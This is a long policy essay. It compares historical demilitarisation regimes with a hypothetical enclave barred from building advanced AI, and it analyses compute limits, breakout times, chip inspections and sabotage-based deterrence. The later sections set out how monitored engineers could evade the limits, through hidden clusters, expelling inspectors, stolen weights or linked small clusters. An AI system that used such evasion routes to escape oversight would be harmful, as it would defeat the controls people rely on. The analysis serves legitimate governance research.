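Åland is a Swedish-speaking archipelago of about 30,000 people between Finland and Sweden. Russia held it in 1854, when British and French forces destroyed a half-built Russian fortress there during the Crimean War. The peace settlement of 1856 forbade Russia to fortify the islands or keep any military or naval establishment on them. Britain and France imposed the ban, as Hannikainen (1994) notes in *The Continued Validity of the Demilitarised and Neutralised Status*.

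When Finland became independent in 1917, the Ålanders wanted to rejoin Sweden, and they refused the autonomy Finland offered in 1920. The League of Nations settled the dispute in 1921 by awarding the islands to Finland, on condition that it protect the residents' language, land ownership and self-government. Ten states, including Finland and Sweden, then signed a convention that kept the islands demilitarised and made them neutral. The Soviet Union didn't sign it, but made its own agreement with Finland in 1940.

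Governments agreed to disarm Åland, and the islanders had little say. *International guarantees for territorial autonomies* (Spiliopoulou Åkermark, 2025) cites research by Ida Jansson, who found that the Åland parliament "felt compelled" to adopt the Finnish law containing the League's guarantees. The islanders later came to support the demilitarisation, and in a March 2026 survey 73 per cent of them wanted to keep it.

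Finland may not build forts or station troops on the Åland islands. It may temporarily send in light warships totalling up to 6,000 tons, and its military aircraft may fly over but not land. If a sudden attack endangers the islands' neutrality, Article 7 of the 1921 convention requires Finland to repel the attacker until the other signatories can intervene. Ålanders are exempt from conscription. The law lets them serve in pilotage, lighthouses or civil administration instead, but nobody has ever organised this.

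Åland's 30-member parliament makes the law on schools, health care, the environment, policing, post and broadcasting, according to *The special status of the Åland Islands*, by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. Finland keeps foreign affairs, the courts, customs, state taxes and most civil and criminal law. Åland can also refuse to apply treaties that conflict with its own powers, so Finland needed its consent before European Community law could apply there. Åland obtained exemptions that protected its land rules and the sale of tax-free goods on its ferries, according to nordics.info's *The Legal Basis of Åland’s Demilitarization and Neutralization*.

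Åland's worst disputes with Finland have had little to do with the ban on fortifying the islands. In 1924 Finland's president rejected 30 of the 62 bills that Åland's new parliament sent him. He could reject a bill if it exceeded Åland's powers or conflicted with the "general interest of the republic". A joint body of jurists from Åland and the mainland was already involved, but it had no formal role in the review until 1951. That year the two sides argued about land rights, funding, a radio station and the exemption from military service.

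Åland's parliament had the right to complain to the League's Council, but only through the Finnish government, which would attach its own comments. The Council then had to consult an international court on any legal question. The Ålanders never used this right, and Spiliopoulou Åkermark calls it "frozen" because the United Nations did not take over the Council's role when the League dissolved in 1946. Alarik Häggblom, who headed the Åland government in 1974, thought the guarantee had eased relations simply by existing, because it let the islanders believe their future was secure within Finland.

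Russia still monitors Åland through a consulate in Mariehamn, the islands' only town. The 1940 agreement gave the consulate the job of checking compliance and the right to request joint investigations, though none has taken place in recent decades. Finland closed Russia's consulate in Turku in 2023 but left this one open, because closing it would begin to dismantle the treaties. An enclave's founders should expect inspectors to be similarly hard to remove, even if residents come to see them as enemies.

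### Finland's argument about ending it

Russia's invasion of Ukraine made many Finns doubt Åland's demilitarisation. Alpo Rusi, a former presidential adviser, calls Åland "the Achilles' heel of Finland's defence" because Russia could exploit the absence of troops there. In a 2022 poll, 58 per cent of mainland Finns supported a military presence on the islands.

Peifer (2026), in *Why Norway and Finland Should Preserve Two of Europe's Most Important Demilitarized Zones*, replies that Finland can defend Åland with aircraft, minelayers and fast amphibious units based elsewhere. He thinks ending the treaties would add little military strength, give Russia a pretext to act and damage Finland's reputation for keeping agreements. Finnish planners who disagree say that sensors, surveyed firing positions and hardened communications need preparation in peacetime. Their objection is fair because Article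 7 allows Finland to fight for Åland, but the convention restricts what it can build there beforehand.

Leaving would also be legally difficult, since none of the treaties contains an exit clause. The Finnish foreign ministry's *Report on the special status of Åland under international law* (2023) adds that the status has become customary law in Europe, which would make it binding even without the treaties. In a military university thesis, Daniel Forsell, a Finnish general staff officer, proposes that Finland end the 1856 and 1921 conventions by agreement with the signatories and then cancel the 1940 agreement on its own. But a government report of April 2026 recommended no change.

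In August 2026 Finland's conscripts' union called for Ålanders to do military or civilian service like everyone else, according to Nya Åland's *Beväringsförbundet vill se värnplikt på Åland* (2026). In November the government proposed allowing the state to expropriate property in Åland on national security grounds. The proposal would also require Åland to refuse business permits for activities that threaten security. Nordic Defence Sector's *Finland wants to be able to redeem properties in Åland* (2026) quotes the defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, as saying that hostile actors could use property to destabilise the country.

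An order trying to prevent secret data centres could make the same argument about warehouses and power stations in an enclave. But each expropriation in Åland would require the consent of the Åland government, and the amendment requires the approval of the Åland parliament. The islanders can therefore stop Finland from extending its security powers over them. An enclave would benefit more from such a veto than from a precise definition of forbidden technology, because the definition will become outdated.

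### The Compacts of Free Association

The Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau are independent Pacific states with their own seats at the United Nations. The United States administered them after the Second World War, and their voters later approved agreements called Compacts of Free Association. The compacts with the Marshall Islands and Micronesia took effect in 1986, and Palau's in 1994.

The compacts give the United States full authority over the islands' defence. It must defend them as it would defend itself, and it may keep out any other country's armed forces. The three states have police and patrol boats but no armies. Outside defence, they elect their own governments, make their own laws and conduct their own foreign relations. Their citizens may live and work in the United States without a visa.

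The compacts with the Marshall Islands and Micronesia also give the United States a defence veto. Each island government must refrain from any action that the United States, after consulting it, decides is incompatible with the American defence role. An island government can object in person to the American secretaries of state and defence, but the compacts' arbitration procedure does not cover defence, so the United States makes the final decision.

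Even so, the islands have considerable freedom. Micronesia recognises the government in Beijing, while the other two recognise Taiwan. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, sued all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. It also brought a separate case against the United States in an American court. It lost some of these cases and could not proceed with the others, but the United States did not stop it from suing.

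A broad definition of defence can still affect civilian life. In 2020 American officials warned Micronesia about a Chinese company's bid to lay an undersea telecommunications cable. The tender ended without a contract, and the United States, Australia and Japan later agreed to pay for a cable themselves. In Palau, the compact conflicted with the constitution, which barred nuclear weapons unless three-quarters of voters approved an exception. Palauans voted on the compact repeatedly from 1983. A majority usually approved it, but never the required three-quarters. They then amended the constitution to require only a simple majority, and passed the compact in 1993 with about 68 per cent of the vote.

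Palau's consent was real, but its much larger partner was able to wait for it. An enclave's parliament might reject a ban several times and still end up with it, particularly if medicines or money depended on the result. Leaving can be hard too. An island state can end its compact after a popular vote, but related agreements preserve the American right to exclude foreign forces even then.

### Germany after 1919

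After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and abolished conscription. It also banned Germany from having tanks, submarines, military aircraft, poison gas or a general staff. Germany had to keep troops and forts out of the Rhineland, on its western border. The elected National Assembly accepted the treaty in June 1919 under an Allied threat to resume the war.

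Germany kept its parliament, courts and elections, but the military limits also restricted civilian life. Article 177 of the Treaty of Versailles forbade universities, veterans' societies, and shooting and touring clubs to concern themselves with military matters. In 1922 the Allies restricted the speed, altitude and payload of civilian aircraft, because an airliner could be turned into a bomber. They lifted most of these restrictions in 1926. A ban on building advanced AI could similarly lead to limits on what an enclave's universities may teach, and on hospital computers that might help to train a model.

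Allied inspectors destroyed many weapons before they left in 1927, but the German army evaded the limits throughout the decade. It disguised its general staff as an ordinary office and designed submarines through a company in the Netherlands. It also trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors had no access.

The secrecy damaged self-government in Germany. The army concealed spending from parliament, and when the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann revealed the army's work with the Soviets in December 1926, the government fell the next day. In 1931 a court convicted the editor Carl von Ossietzky of betraying military secrets because his magazine had reported on the hidden air force. Journalists went to prison for exposing treaty violations, while the officers responsible did not. If the enclave's engineers began a secret project, they might likewise have to hide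 it from their own parliament, and residents who reported them could look like traitors.

Adolf Hitler openly announced conscription and an air force in 1935, and sent troops into the Rhineland a year later. The limits might have lasted longer if more Germans had thought them fair. The treaty presented German disarmament as the first step towards a general limitation of arms, but the other powers never agreed on one, so German nationalists had a complaint much like India's against the nuclear treaty. This doesn't prove that unfairness caused the limits to collapse, because Hitler wanted conquest and the Allies could have stopped him in 1936 but chose not to.

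### Iraq after 1991

The UN Security Council imposed narrower limits on Iraq after an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up chemical and biological weapons, missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and any attempt to make nuclear weapons. It could keep its army and shorter-range missiles. Iraq's government accepted in writing, but it had just lost the war and was under a trade embargo that would continue until it complied.

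Inspectors could go almost anywhere, and they found and destroyed a great deal, but Iraq constantly obstructed them. In September 1991 Iraqi forces held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it had found documents about the nuclear programme. Iraq did not admit to having had an offensive biological weapons programme until 1995. The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed the country. Soon afterwards, reports that American intelligence had used the inspections for its own purposes supported Iraq's complaint that the inspectors were spies.

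Iraq is weak evidence about democratic self-government under a limit on weapons, because Saddam Hussein's dictatorship allowed none. It is better evidence of how far such a limit can spread. From 1996 Iraq could sell oil to buy food and other civilian goods, but the UN controlled the account that held the money, and members of a Security Council committee could delay contracts. They held up chlorine and water treatment equipment, for instance, because these might have military uses, so outsiders trying to control weapons also ended up making decisions about drinking water.

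Disarming did not end the suspicion either. The American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004, after the invasion, that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and ended its nuclear programme the same year. Saddam had left some doubt about this, partly to deter Iran. But even a cooperative government would have struggled to prove that it had hidden nothing. An enclave would find that even harder, because a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can fit on a few storage drives.

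### Demilitarisation as the price of a Palestinian state

Palestinians already live under a limited form of demilitarisation. The 1995 interim agreement with Israel allows the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, to have armed police but no army. Israel remains responsible for defence against external threats. It also restricts imports of "dual-use" goods, such as certain chemicals and communications equipment, which have both civilian and military uses. The World Bank estimated in 2019 that relaxing these restrictions could make the West Bank's economy 6 per cent larger by 2025, and Gaza's 11 per cent larger.

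Most serious proposals for a Palestinian state would deny it an army. In 2000 President Bill Clinton noted that Israel wanted a "demilitarized state" and the Palestinians "a state with limited arms", and he suggested "non-militarized" as a compromise. Under his proposal, Palestine would have had strong police and an international force on its borders. The Trump administration's 2020 plan was much stricter. It would have let Israel control Palestine's airspace, destroy any facility there that it considered hostile, and block any Palestinian security agreement that it judged harmful. Israel, the neighbour that Palestinians most feared, would therefore have enforced Palestine's demilitarisation and held a veto over its defence.

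Israelis who favour strict limits point out that Israel's main cities lie within easy range of the West Bank. Israel withdrew its settlers and troops from Gaza in 2005. The militant group Hamas seized power there in 2007, and on 7 October 2023 it led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Many Israelis conclude from this that a promise to stay unarmed is worthless unless Israel can enforce it. Some think even a demilitarised Palestinian state would be too dangerous, since a sovereign government could later reject the limits.

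Palestinians reply that they need protection too, from Israeli troops and from violent settlers. They also object that if Israel controls the borders and airspace and keeps the right to raid, the occupation will in effect continue. Mahmoud Abbas, the Palestinian president, nevertheless accepted the central demand in a June 2025 letter to the French and Saudi leaders, writing that a Palestinian state had no intention of being militarised, provided it received international protection. His authority to make that promise is weak, because he last won an election in 2005. Hamas said in August 2025 that it would not disarm until there was an independent state.

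In September 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 142 to 10 for a declaration that welcomed Abbas's commitment, and Britain, France, Canada and Australia recognised Palestine. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had endorsed a demilitarised Palestinian state in 2009, but now said there would be no Palestinian state west of the Jordan. In November the Security Council authorised an international force to help demilitarise Gaza, and said only that conditions for statehood "may" eventually exist. The United States announced the start of the demilitarisation phase in January 2026.

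Palestinians were being asked to disarm before anyone had guaranteed them a state. The founders of an enclave could face the same problem. If they dismantled their AI programme before they were recognised, they would have nothing left to withhold. An exchange in stages would be safer, with the founders closing each facility as the order handed over a piece of territory or a legal right.

### Why the results differ

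| Case | Main fear behind the limit | Who accepted it | Who decides disputes about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Åland | Other powers using the islands | Finland and other states, and later most residents | The League until 1946, now mainly governments |
| Compacts | Other powers using the islands | Island voters | The United States, on defence |
| Germany | Germany itself | An elected assembly, under threat of war | The victors |
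| Iraq | Iraq itself | A dictator, after defeat | The Security Council |
| Palestinian state | Palestinian militants and foreign armies | Abbas, with conditions | Israel in the 2020 plan, outsiders in others |

Åland was demilitarised because Sweden feared a Russian base near Stockholm, not because anyone feared the Ålanders. In the Pacific islands, the United States wanted to keep rival navies out. Most residents of these places had never wanted the weapons they gave up, whereas Germany and Iraq had to give up weapons their leaders very much wanted, and outsiders had to keep searching for them.

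The enclave would contain both situations. Its million and a half residents who want no advanced AI are in roughly the Ålanders' position, but the surrounding order would fear the engineers for what they know how to build. If the order split into rival AI blocs, each might also want to stop the other from hiding a project in the enclave, which would make the comparison with Åland closer. That comparison would probably still matter less than the other one while any of the engineers were alive and able to work.

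A ban is easier to keep narrow when it covers something with no civilian use. A fort has none and is easy to see, so inspectors looking for one can ignore schools and hospitals. Controls on aircraft, chlorine and computers tend to spread, because any civilian use could hide a banned one. The ban on advanced AI would be a control of this kind, so the Åland model would suit a rule against missiles better than a rule against AI.

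Several guarantors and an outside court can help, but the other territories the League supervised show that the details matter. In Memel, a German-speaking district under Lithuanian rule, the local authorities had no right to bring a case themselves. Lithuania created a special court to interpret the district's statute, and the political scientist Thorsten Kalijarvi complained that this made Lithuania both judge and party. In Upper Silesia, which Germany and Poland had divided, a commission with a Swiss president received 2,283 petitions from minorities over 15 years and settled 1,929 of them amicably. The commission did not deal with arms, but an enclave would need a similar body, with local staff and a neutral head who could act before a quarrel about an inspection became a crisis.

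The Free City of Danzig had stronger outside protection than Åland. It could not build forts or host a military base without the League's permission, and a League commissioner ruled on its disputes with Poland. Danzig and Poland appealed these rulings so often that the city was on the agenda of nearly every League Council session until late 1927. But the Nazis won the city's election in 1933 and dismantled its freedoms, and Germany annexed it in 1939. The commissioner could do little once both the city's government and Germany wanted the arrangement to end.

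Danzig appears much less often than Åland in discussions of successful autonomy, which is a reason for caution. The accepted cases are few, their populations are small, and people chose them as examples after they had lasted. Since 1998, Finland's foreign ministry and the Åland government have also run a joint group to promote the "Åland Example" abroad. Someone choosing a model in 1938 would probably have passed over Åland, because Finland and Sweden were then trying to remilitarise the islands.

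## How would the limit be drawn, checked and enforced?

A ban on advanced AI needs a limit that somebody can measure, because advanced AI is harder to recognise than a fort on Åland, which an inspector could see from a boat. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Soares does, and wrote their draft treaty for governments that want to stop everyone, themselves included, from building superintelligence. The surrounding order would instead limit a small enclave while the order's own AI kept improving. That would make the enclave's chips easier to control but better algorithms much harder to keep out.

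### What the draft forbids

The draft's main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. It prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and lets anyone carry out smaller ones freely. The upper limit was already low in 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had taken about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous AI. The draft would let people keep using existing models.

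Another limit applies to hardware. Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. H100s are Nvidia data-centre chips, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would track down existing chips, follow new ones from the factory and check what their owners used them for.

The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or make cheating harder to detect, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. This ban is proposed reluctantly, on the argument that AI would keep improving through better algorithms if a treaty limited only computing power.

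In the enclave of two million, the data centre would almost certainly have more than 16 chips, so inspectors would be there permanently. The engineers could train small models without telling anyone but could never again train anything like their earlier models, while most other residents would notice little change.

An enclave's founders should pay close attention to who can change the thresholds. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the draft treaty and could change its thresholds after it took effect. In a version for enclaves, the surrounding order would presumably hold that power alone.

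### How long cheating would take

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's top speed in a common number format, sixteen chips perform 6.4 × 10^15 a second. At that rate, they would reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, in 18 days and 10^24 operations in just under five years.

A hidden cluster of that size seems slow enough to catch. The declared data centre is more worrying, because if it had 1,000 of these chips, the engineers could expel the inspectors and reach 10^24 in 29 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan may leave too short a breakout time. If the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would also lose the AI they already use.

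Crossing the limit would break the treaty but would not necessarily produce anything dangerous. If a dangerous model took 10^27 operations, 16 chips would need about 5,000 years to perform them, and the data centre would need about 79 years.

The calculation may also be too reassuring, because it assumes that the engineers start from nothing. They could instead improve an existing model through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. An enclave that kept a copy of a strong model would begin its secret project with most of the work already done.

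### Better algorithms shorten the time

The five-year figure also holds only if algorithms never improve. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a project that starts t years after the treaty takes 5/g^t years on the same chips.

Estimates of g vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a historical average of three, and add that progress can come in jumps, since the transformer architecture alone reduced the computing needed about sevenfold. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI finds that the requirement falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates by close to a factor of ten.

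*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) implies a lower figure. Patel and Han trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year.

The table gives the time that 16 chips would need to match what 10^24 operations could achieve when the treaty was signed.

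| Project starts | Twofold progress a year | Threefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| After 1 year | 2.5 years | 20 months | 6 months |
| After 2 years | 15 months | 7 months | 18 days |
| After 3 years | 7 months | 67 days | 2 days |
| After 5 years | 57 days | 7 days | 26 minutes |

The last few entries are only extrapolations, since nobody knows whether such progress could continue that long or whether a model that good would fit on so few chips. The five-year figure at signing also overstates the time needed. If methods improved threefold a year, engineers who waited 18 months for better ones and then trained for 11 months would finish in about two and a half years, rather than the five it would take if they started at once.

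To keep the breakout time at five years, the surrounding order would have to cut the permitted cluster from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. The 10^24 limit would also have to fall, reaching 10^22 in a little over four years, or in two years if progress were tenfold a year. The draft requires no monitoring below 10^22.

### The newest measurements

Several reports from late 2026 suggest that progress has accelerated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, drew on Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, although it would not have been surprised if the true figure were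 1.3 or three times. METR thought AI itself might account for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Faster growth in the scale of training did not explain the acceleration.

If algorithmic progress was previously threefold a year and the entire doubling came from better algorithms, the new rate would be ninefold a year, close to the last column of the table. This conversion is rough because METR measured benchmark scores, not the computing needed to reach them.

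OpenAI had published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis of the data, released on 24 November, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year and then, from February 2026, by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster. That sevenfold increase should not be used in the breakout calculation, because loss also falls when a company trains on more chips, and the figure doesn't separate better algorithms from bigger training runs.

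The jump may also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once and had spare computing power. Other measures of capability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes this difference to variation in how well models use longer outputs.

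Small projects may also benefit less than large ones from better algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little at small scale. In his invented example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. This gives some reason to prefer the table's twofold column for an enclave with few chips. But a run lasting years on 16 chips would not be small, and Patel and Han's experiments went only up to 10^19 operations. A cautious order would plan for at least threefold progress and treat tenfold as a serious risk.

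### Where the enclave would get its algorithms

If every country obeyed the draft's research ban, algorithmic progress would mostly stop and the 16-chip limit could last. But after a handover, the order surrounding the enclave would presumably keep doing research. The enclave's engineers would not need to discover the new methods themselves if they could learn them from a published paper, a visiting relative or the software inside a leased machine.

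The order could keep its methods secret or lower the enclave's limit whenever one leaked. Secrecy would have to cover data as well as code, because Patel and Han attribute most of the efficiency gain to data. Textbooks and explanations written by a superintelligence might be extremely good training material, so the order might restrict the books it sent to the enclave's schools.

The treaty could set a formula for reducing the limit each year, so that the order could not lower it at will. The formula would need an agreed estimate of progress, but present estimates range from twofold to tenfold. If only the order had the data to measure progress, the formula would give the residents little protection.

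### The surrounding order's growing lead

The same progress that makes a few chips more dangerous should also make the surrounding order stronger. Suppose the order achieves two years of progress, at the old pace, in every calendar year, while the enclave obeys the ban and stands still. After five years the order has moved ahead by ten years of old-style progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent still faster progress, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.)

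Whether this lead would justify a looser limit depends on what the limit is meant to prevent. If the order is worried about a rival, it should compare the enclave's AI with its own. A model that could have threatened the order at signing might be trivial to contain five years later, so the order could leave the limit at 10^24 or even raise it. If the order is worried about an engineered plague, a physics disaster or the torture of digital minds, a fixed level of capability may be dangerous however strong the enclave's neighbours are, and the limit has to fall as algorithms improve.

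This gives the enclave's negotiators a fairly good argument against tightening the limit every year. An order made up only of machines has little to fear from a plague, and an inspector could look for cruelty directly. If rivalry is the main concern, the order should not need to tighten the limit merely because a home computer can now do what once took a data centre. The argument weakens if the order's progress slows, since the enclave could then catch up by learning methods the order found long ago.

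### A limit on what the model can do

A treaty could avoid the yearly reductions by limiting a property of the finished model instead of the computing that went into it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes pretraining loss as a common measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. As Kaplan (2026) describes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each developer would set limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI.

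A limit on loss would automatically account for better pretraining, because engineers who reached the forbidden level with a third of the computing would still have broken the limit. But loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies facing such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which is difficult to make safe, and would spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

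In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tries to measure this gap using models whose developers publish the weights. With pretraining loss held fixed, their capability still rose 52 per cent as fast as that of the leading open models (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If the result applied elsewhere, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it would, especially once a cap made every developer concentrate on the stages after pretraining.

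Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss is also hard to compare between companies, because they use different data and divide text into different units. That would matter less in an enclave with only one developer and one inspector, because the inspector could test every model on the same secret text. But the inspector would need the model itself, and the engineers would have to trust the inspector not to alter or copy their work. A limit on operations lets an inspector object before training begins, so a sensible treaty would probably use operations to decide which projects to examine and tests of the model to decide which to stop.

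### What inspectors would have to see

Electricity use would reveal a large secret project but not a small one. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, so 1,000 of them use about 0.7 megawatts before cooling, which an observant grid operator might notice. Sixteen use about 11 kilowatts, similar to a home charger for an electric car.

Inspectors would therefore have to count chips. Scher and colleagues propose combining factory records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Counting would be easier in an enclave that couldn't make its own chips, because the surrounding order would control every delivery. The main uncertainty would be how many chips the founders had brought with them. Inspectors would also have to watch data links between small sites, because 60 clusters of 16 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about a month if engineers found an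 efficient way to link them.

Counting chips would not be enough, because the same chips can be used to forecast the weather or train a model. Under the draft, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to monitored chips. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later be able to distinguish training from ordinary use, which would allow more freedom with fewer visits. During medium-sized training runs, inspectors would check that engineers used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of secret research.

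Inspecting code exposes confidential information to the inspectors. During METR's review of Anthropic, the company could refuse requests and remove confidential material from the published report. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An enclave would have different secrets, such as patients' records on the machines being inspected. It might reasonably ask for the same right to remove material from the inspectors' published reports, but a right to refuse them access would be hard to justify.

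Inspectors would also monitor the engineers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills for the research they want to ban, and they propose interviewing them and protecting whistleblowers. The enclave's few thousand engineers could be a large share of that number. Four full-time inspectors could interview 3,000 engineers for two hours each every year. The interviews might burden the engineers much more than the inspectors, particularly if inspectors also began to question the engineers' students.

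Interviews work as a check only while people do the research. EconoTimes reports that, according to METR, AI systems had not yet carried out major model-training tasks independently, but an enclave founded after a handover might have access to systems that could. Scher and colleagues concede that once AI can substantially automate AI development, a treaty has to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a modest cluster might soon run many AI researchers, whose work could be missed by interviews with people.

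### Private computers

A gaming graphics card might do a sixth of the useful work of an H100, and would take about 475 years to perform 10^24 operations. If the computation needed to reach a given capability fell to a third each year, then after six years the card could train an equally capable model in eight months, provided the model fitted in its memory. If it fell to a tenth each year, the wait would be only about three years, and training would then take less than six months.

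The enclave might contain 80,000 of these cards, one for every 25 people. Together they would have about 13 times the computing power of the 1,000-chip data centre. Slow home connections would make combining them very inefficient, but an inspector who worried about the data centre would eventually have to consider them too.

One reason Scher and colleagues give for banning research is that, without a ban, they expect consumer computers to become dangerous eventually. They doubt that anyone could monitor all of these computers, and think it is "certainly not morally desirable" to try. The surrounding order could avoid searching homes by supplying only computers that cannot train large models and buying back the old ones. Residents would lose some control over their own machines.

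### Chips compared with uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, because whoever controls the chips can limit who builds advanced AI, as control of uranium limits who builds nuclear weapons. Chips are in some ways easier to control, since a few factories make the advanced ones and a frontier model needs thousands of them.

Once delivered, a chip is harder to monitor than nuclear fuel. When a state secretly diverts uranium, some is missing from the store, but a chip that has been training a forbidden model is still in its rack when the inspector returns. Engineers can also switch a chip from weather forecasting to training in minutes, while a state needs months to turn low-enriched uranium into bomb parts.

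Physics also keeps the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb roughly constant, while the computing needed for a given AI keeps falling, so inspectors who counted every chip could still be using an outdated limit. An AI, unlike a bomb, can be copied. If an engineer stole the weights of a superintelligence from the surrounding order, the enclave would have one without any training run for inspectors to detect. The enclave would still need enough chips to run the model, so the order has a reason to count them even if it has stopped worrying about training.

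### From refused deliveries to bombs

The draft treats states outside the treaty more harshly than members. The coalition would deny them AI chips and chipmaking equipment. If one of them began working towards superintelligence anyway, it would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and eventually the coalition could disrupt the project by other means. An enclave that refused to sign would be treated the same way. It would gain very little by refusing, because it would have few chips and no agreed inspections to show that it wasn't working towards superintelligence, and the order could still stop it from building AI.

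The surrounding order's simplest penalty would be to withhold new chips. This would take effect slowly, because the chips already in the enclave would keep working for years, but it is reversible and would kill nobody directly. The order could also slow or lock the enclave's data centre remotely, if the chips allowed it. Hospital records and the power grid depend on the data centre, so even this moderate step could endanger patients.

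Sabotage would come next. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a deterrence system called "mutual assured AI malfunction", modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals secretly interfere with its training runs, launch cyberattacks on its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They argue that such a project endangers other states whether it succeeds or its builders lose control of it. They also think sabotage is easy enough that the great powers are already close to deterring each other in this way.

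An enclave could not make the threat mutual, because it would have no means of sabotaging the surrounding order's next superintelligence, even if that project endangered its residents. The order's threat to wreck the enclave's computers could still deter its engineers, but it would not restrain the order itself.

Covert sabotage is also a poor way to enforce a treaty. If the order quietly corrupted a training run, the residents could not tell whether the failure was a punishment or a software fault, and the damage might spread to the weather forecasts. The engineers would learn to hide their next project better. Even bombing the building would leave engineers who knew how to start again, perhaps with smaller machines.

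False alarms would be a constant danger. Suppose the order checks the enclave once a day, one check in 1,000 wrongly indicates a forbidden project, and the engineers start a real one once a century. In that century the order would receive about 37 false alarms and at most one true one. If it answered each alarm with an air strike, nearly all the strikes would hit innocent people. It would do much better to ask for an explanation and then visit, provided the breakout time was long enough.

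That time could become very short. The 1,000-chip data centre takes 29 days to reach 10^24 when the agreement is signed, but after two years of threefold progress a year, it could achieve the same result in a little over three days. An order that needed three days to detect and stop cheating would have almost no time to ask questions first. It would have to cut the number of chips, or let software shut the centre down automatically and accept that some shutdowns might be mistaken.

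Defenders of a harsh threat can answer that a credible threat would rarely be carried out. This argument has some merit, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest ways to make deterrence more stable, such as publishing a sequence of responses, being open about what happens in data centres, and building them far from towns. The enclave could follow the last suggestion by moving its research computers out of the building that serves the hospital. The order could then shut down or even destroy those computers without cutting off access to patients' records.

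History offers less support for preventive attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and the world has so far survived both countries having nuclear weapons. That may have been luck, but attacking would have guaranteed a catastrophe to prevent one that might never have happened.

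### A superintelligent inspector

The surrounding order could send a superintelligence to do the checking, which would in some ways be less intrusive. It might tell from brief fluctuations in power use whether a hospital's chip was training a model, without reading the hospital's files. It could give a one-word verdict and delete everything else, like the digital inspector that Bostrom and Shulman propose for private computers. It should also raise fewer false alarms, so the order could be patient when one occurred.

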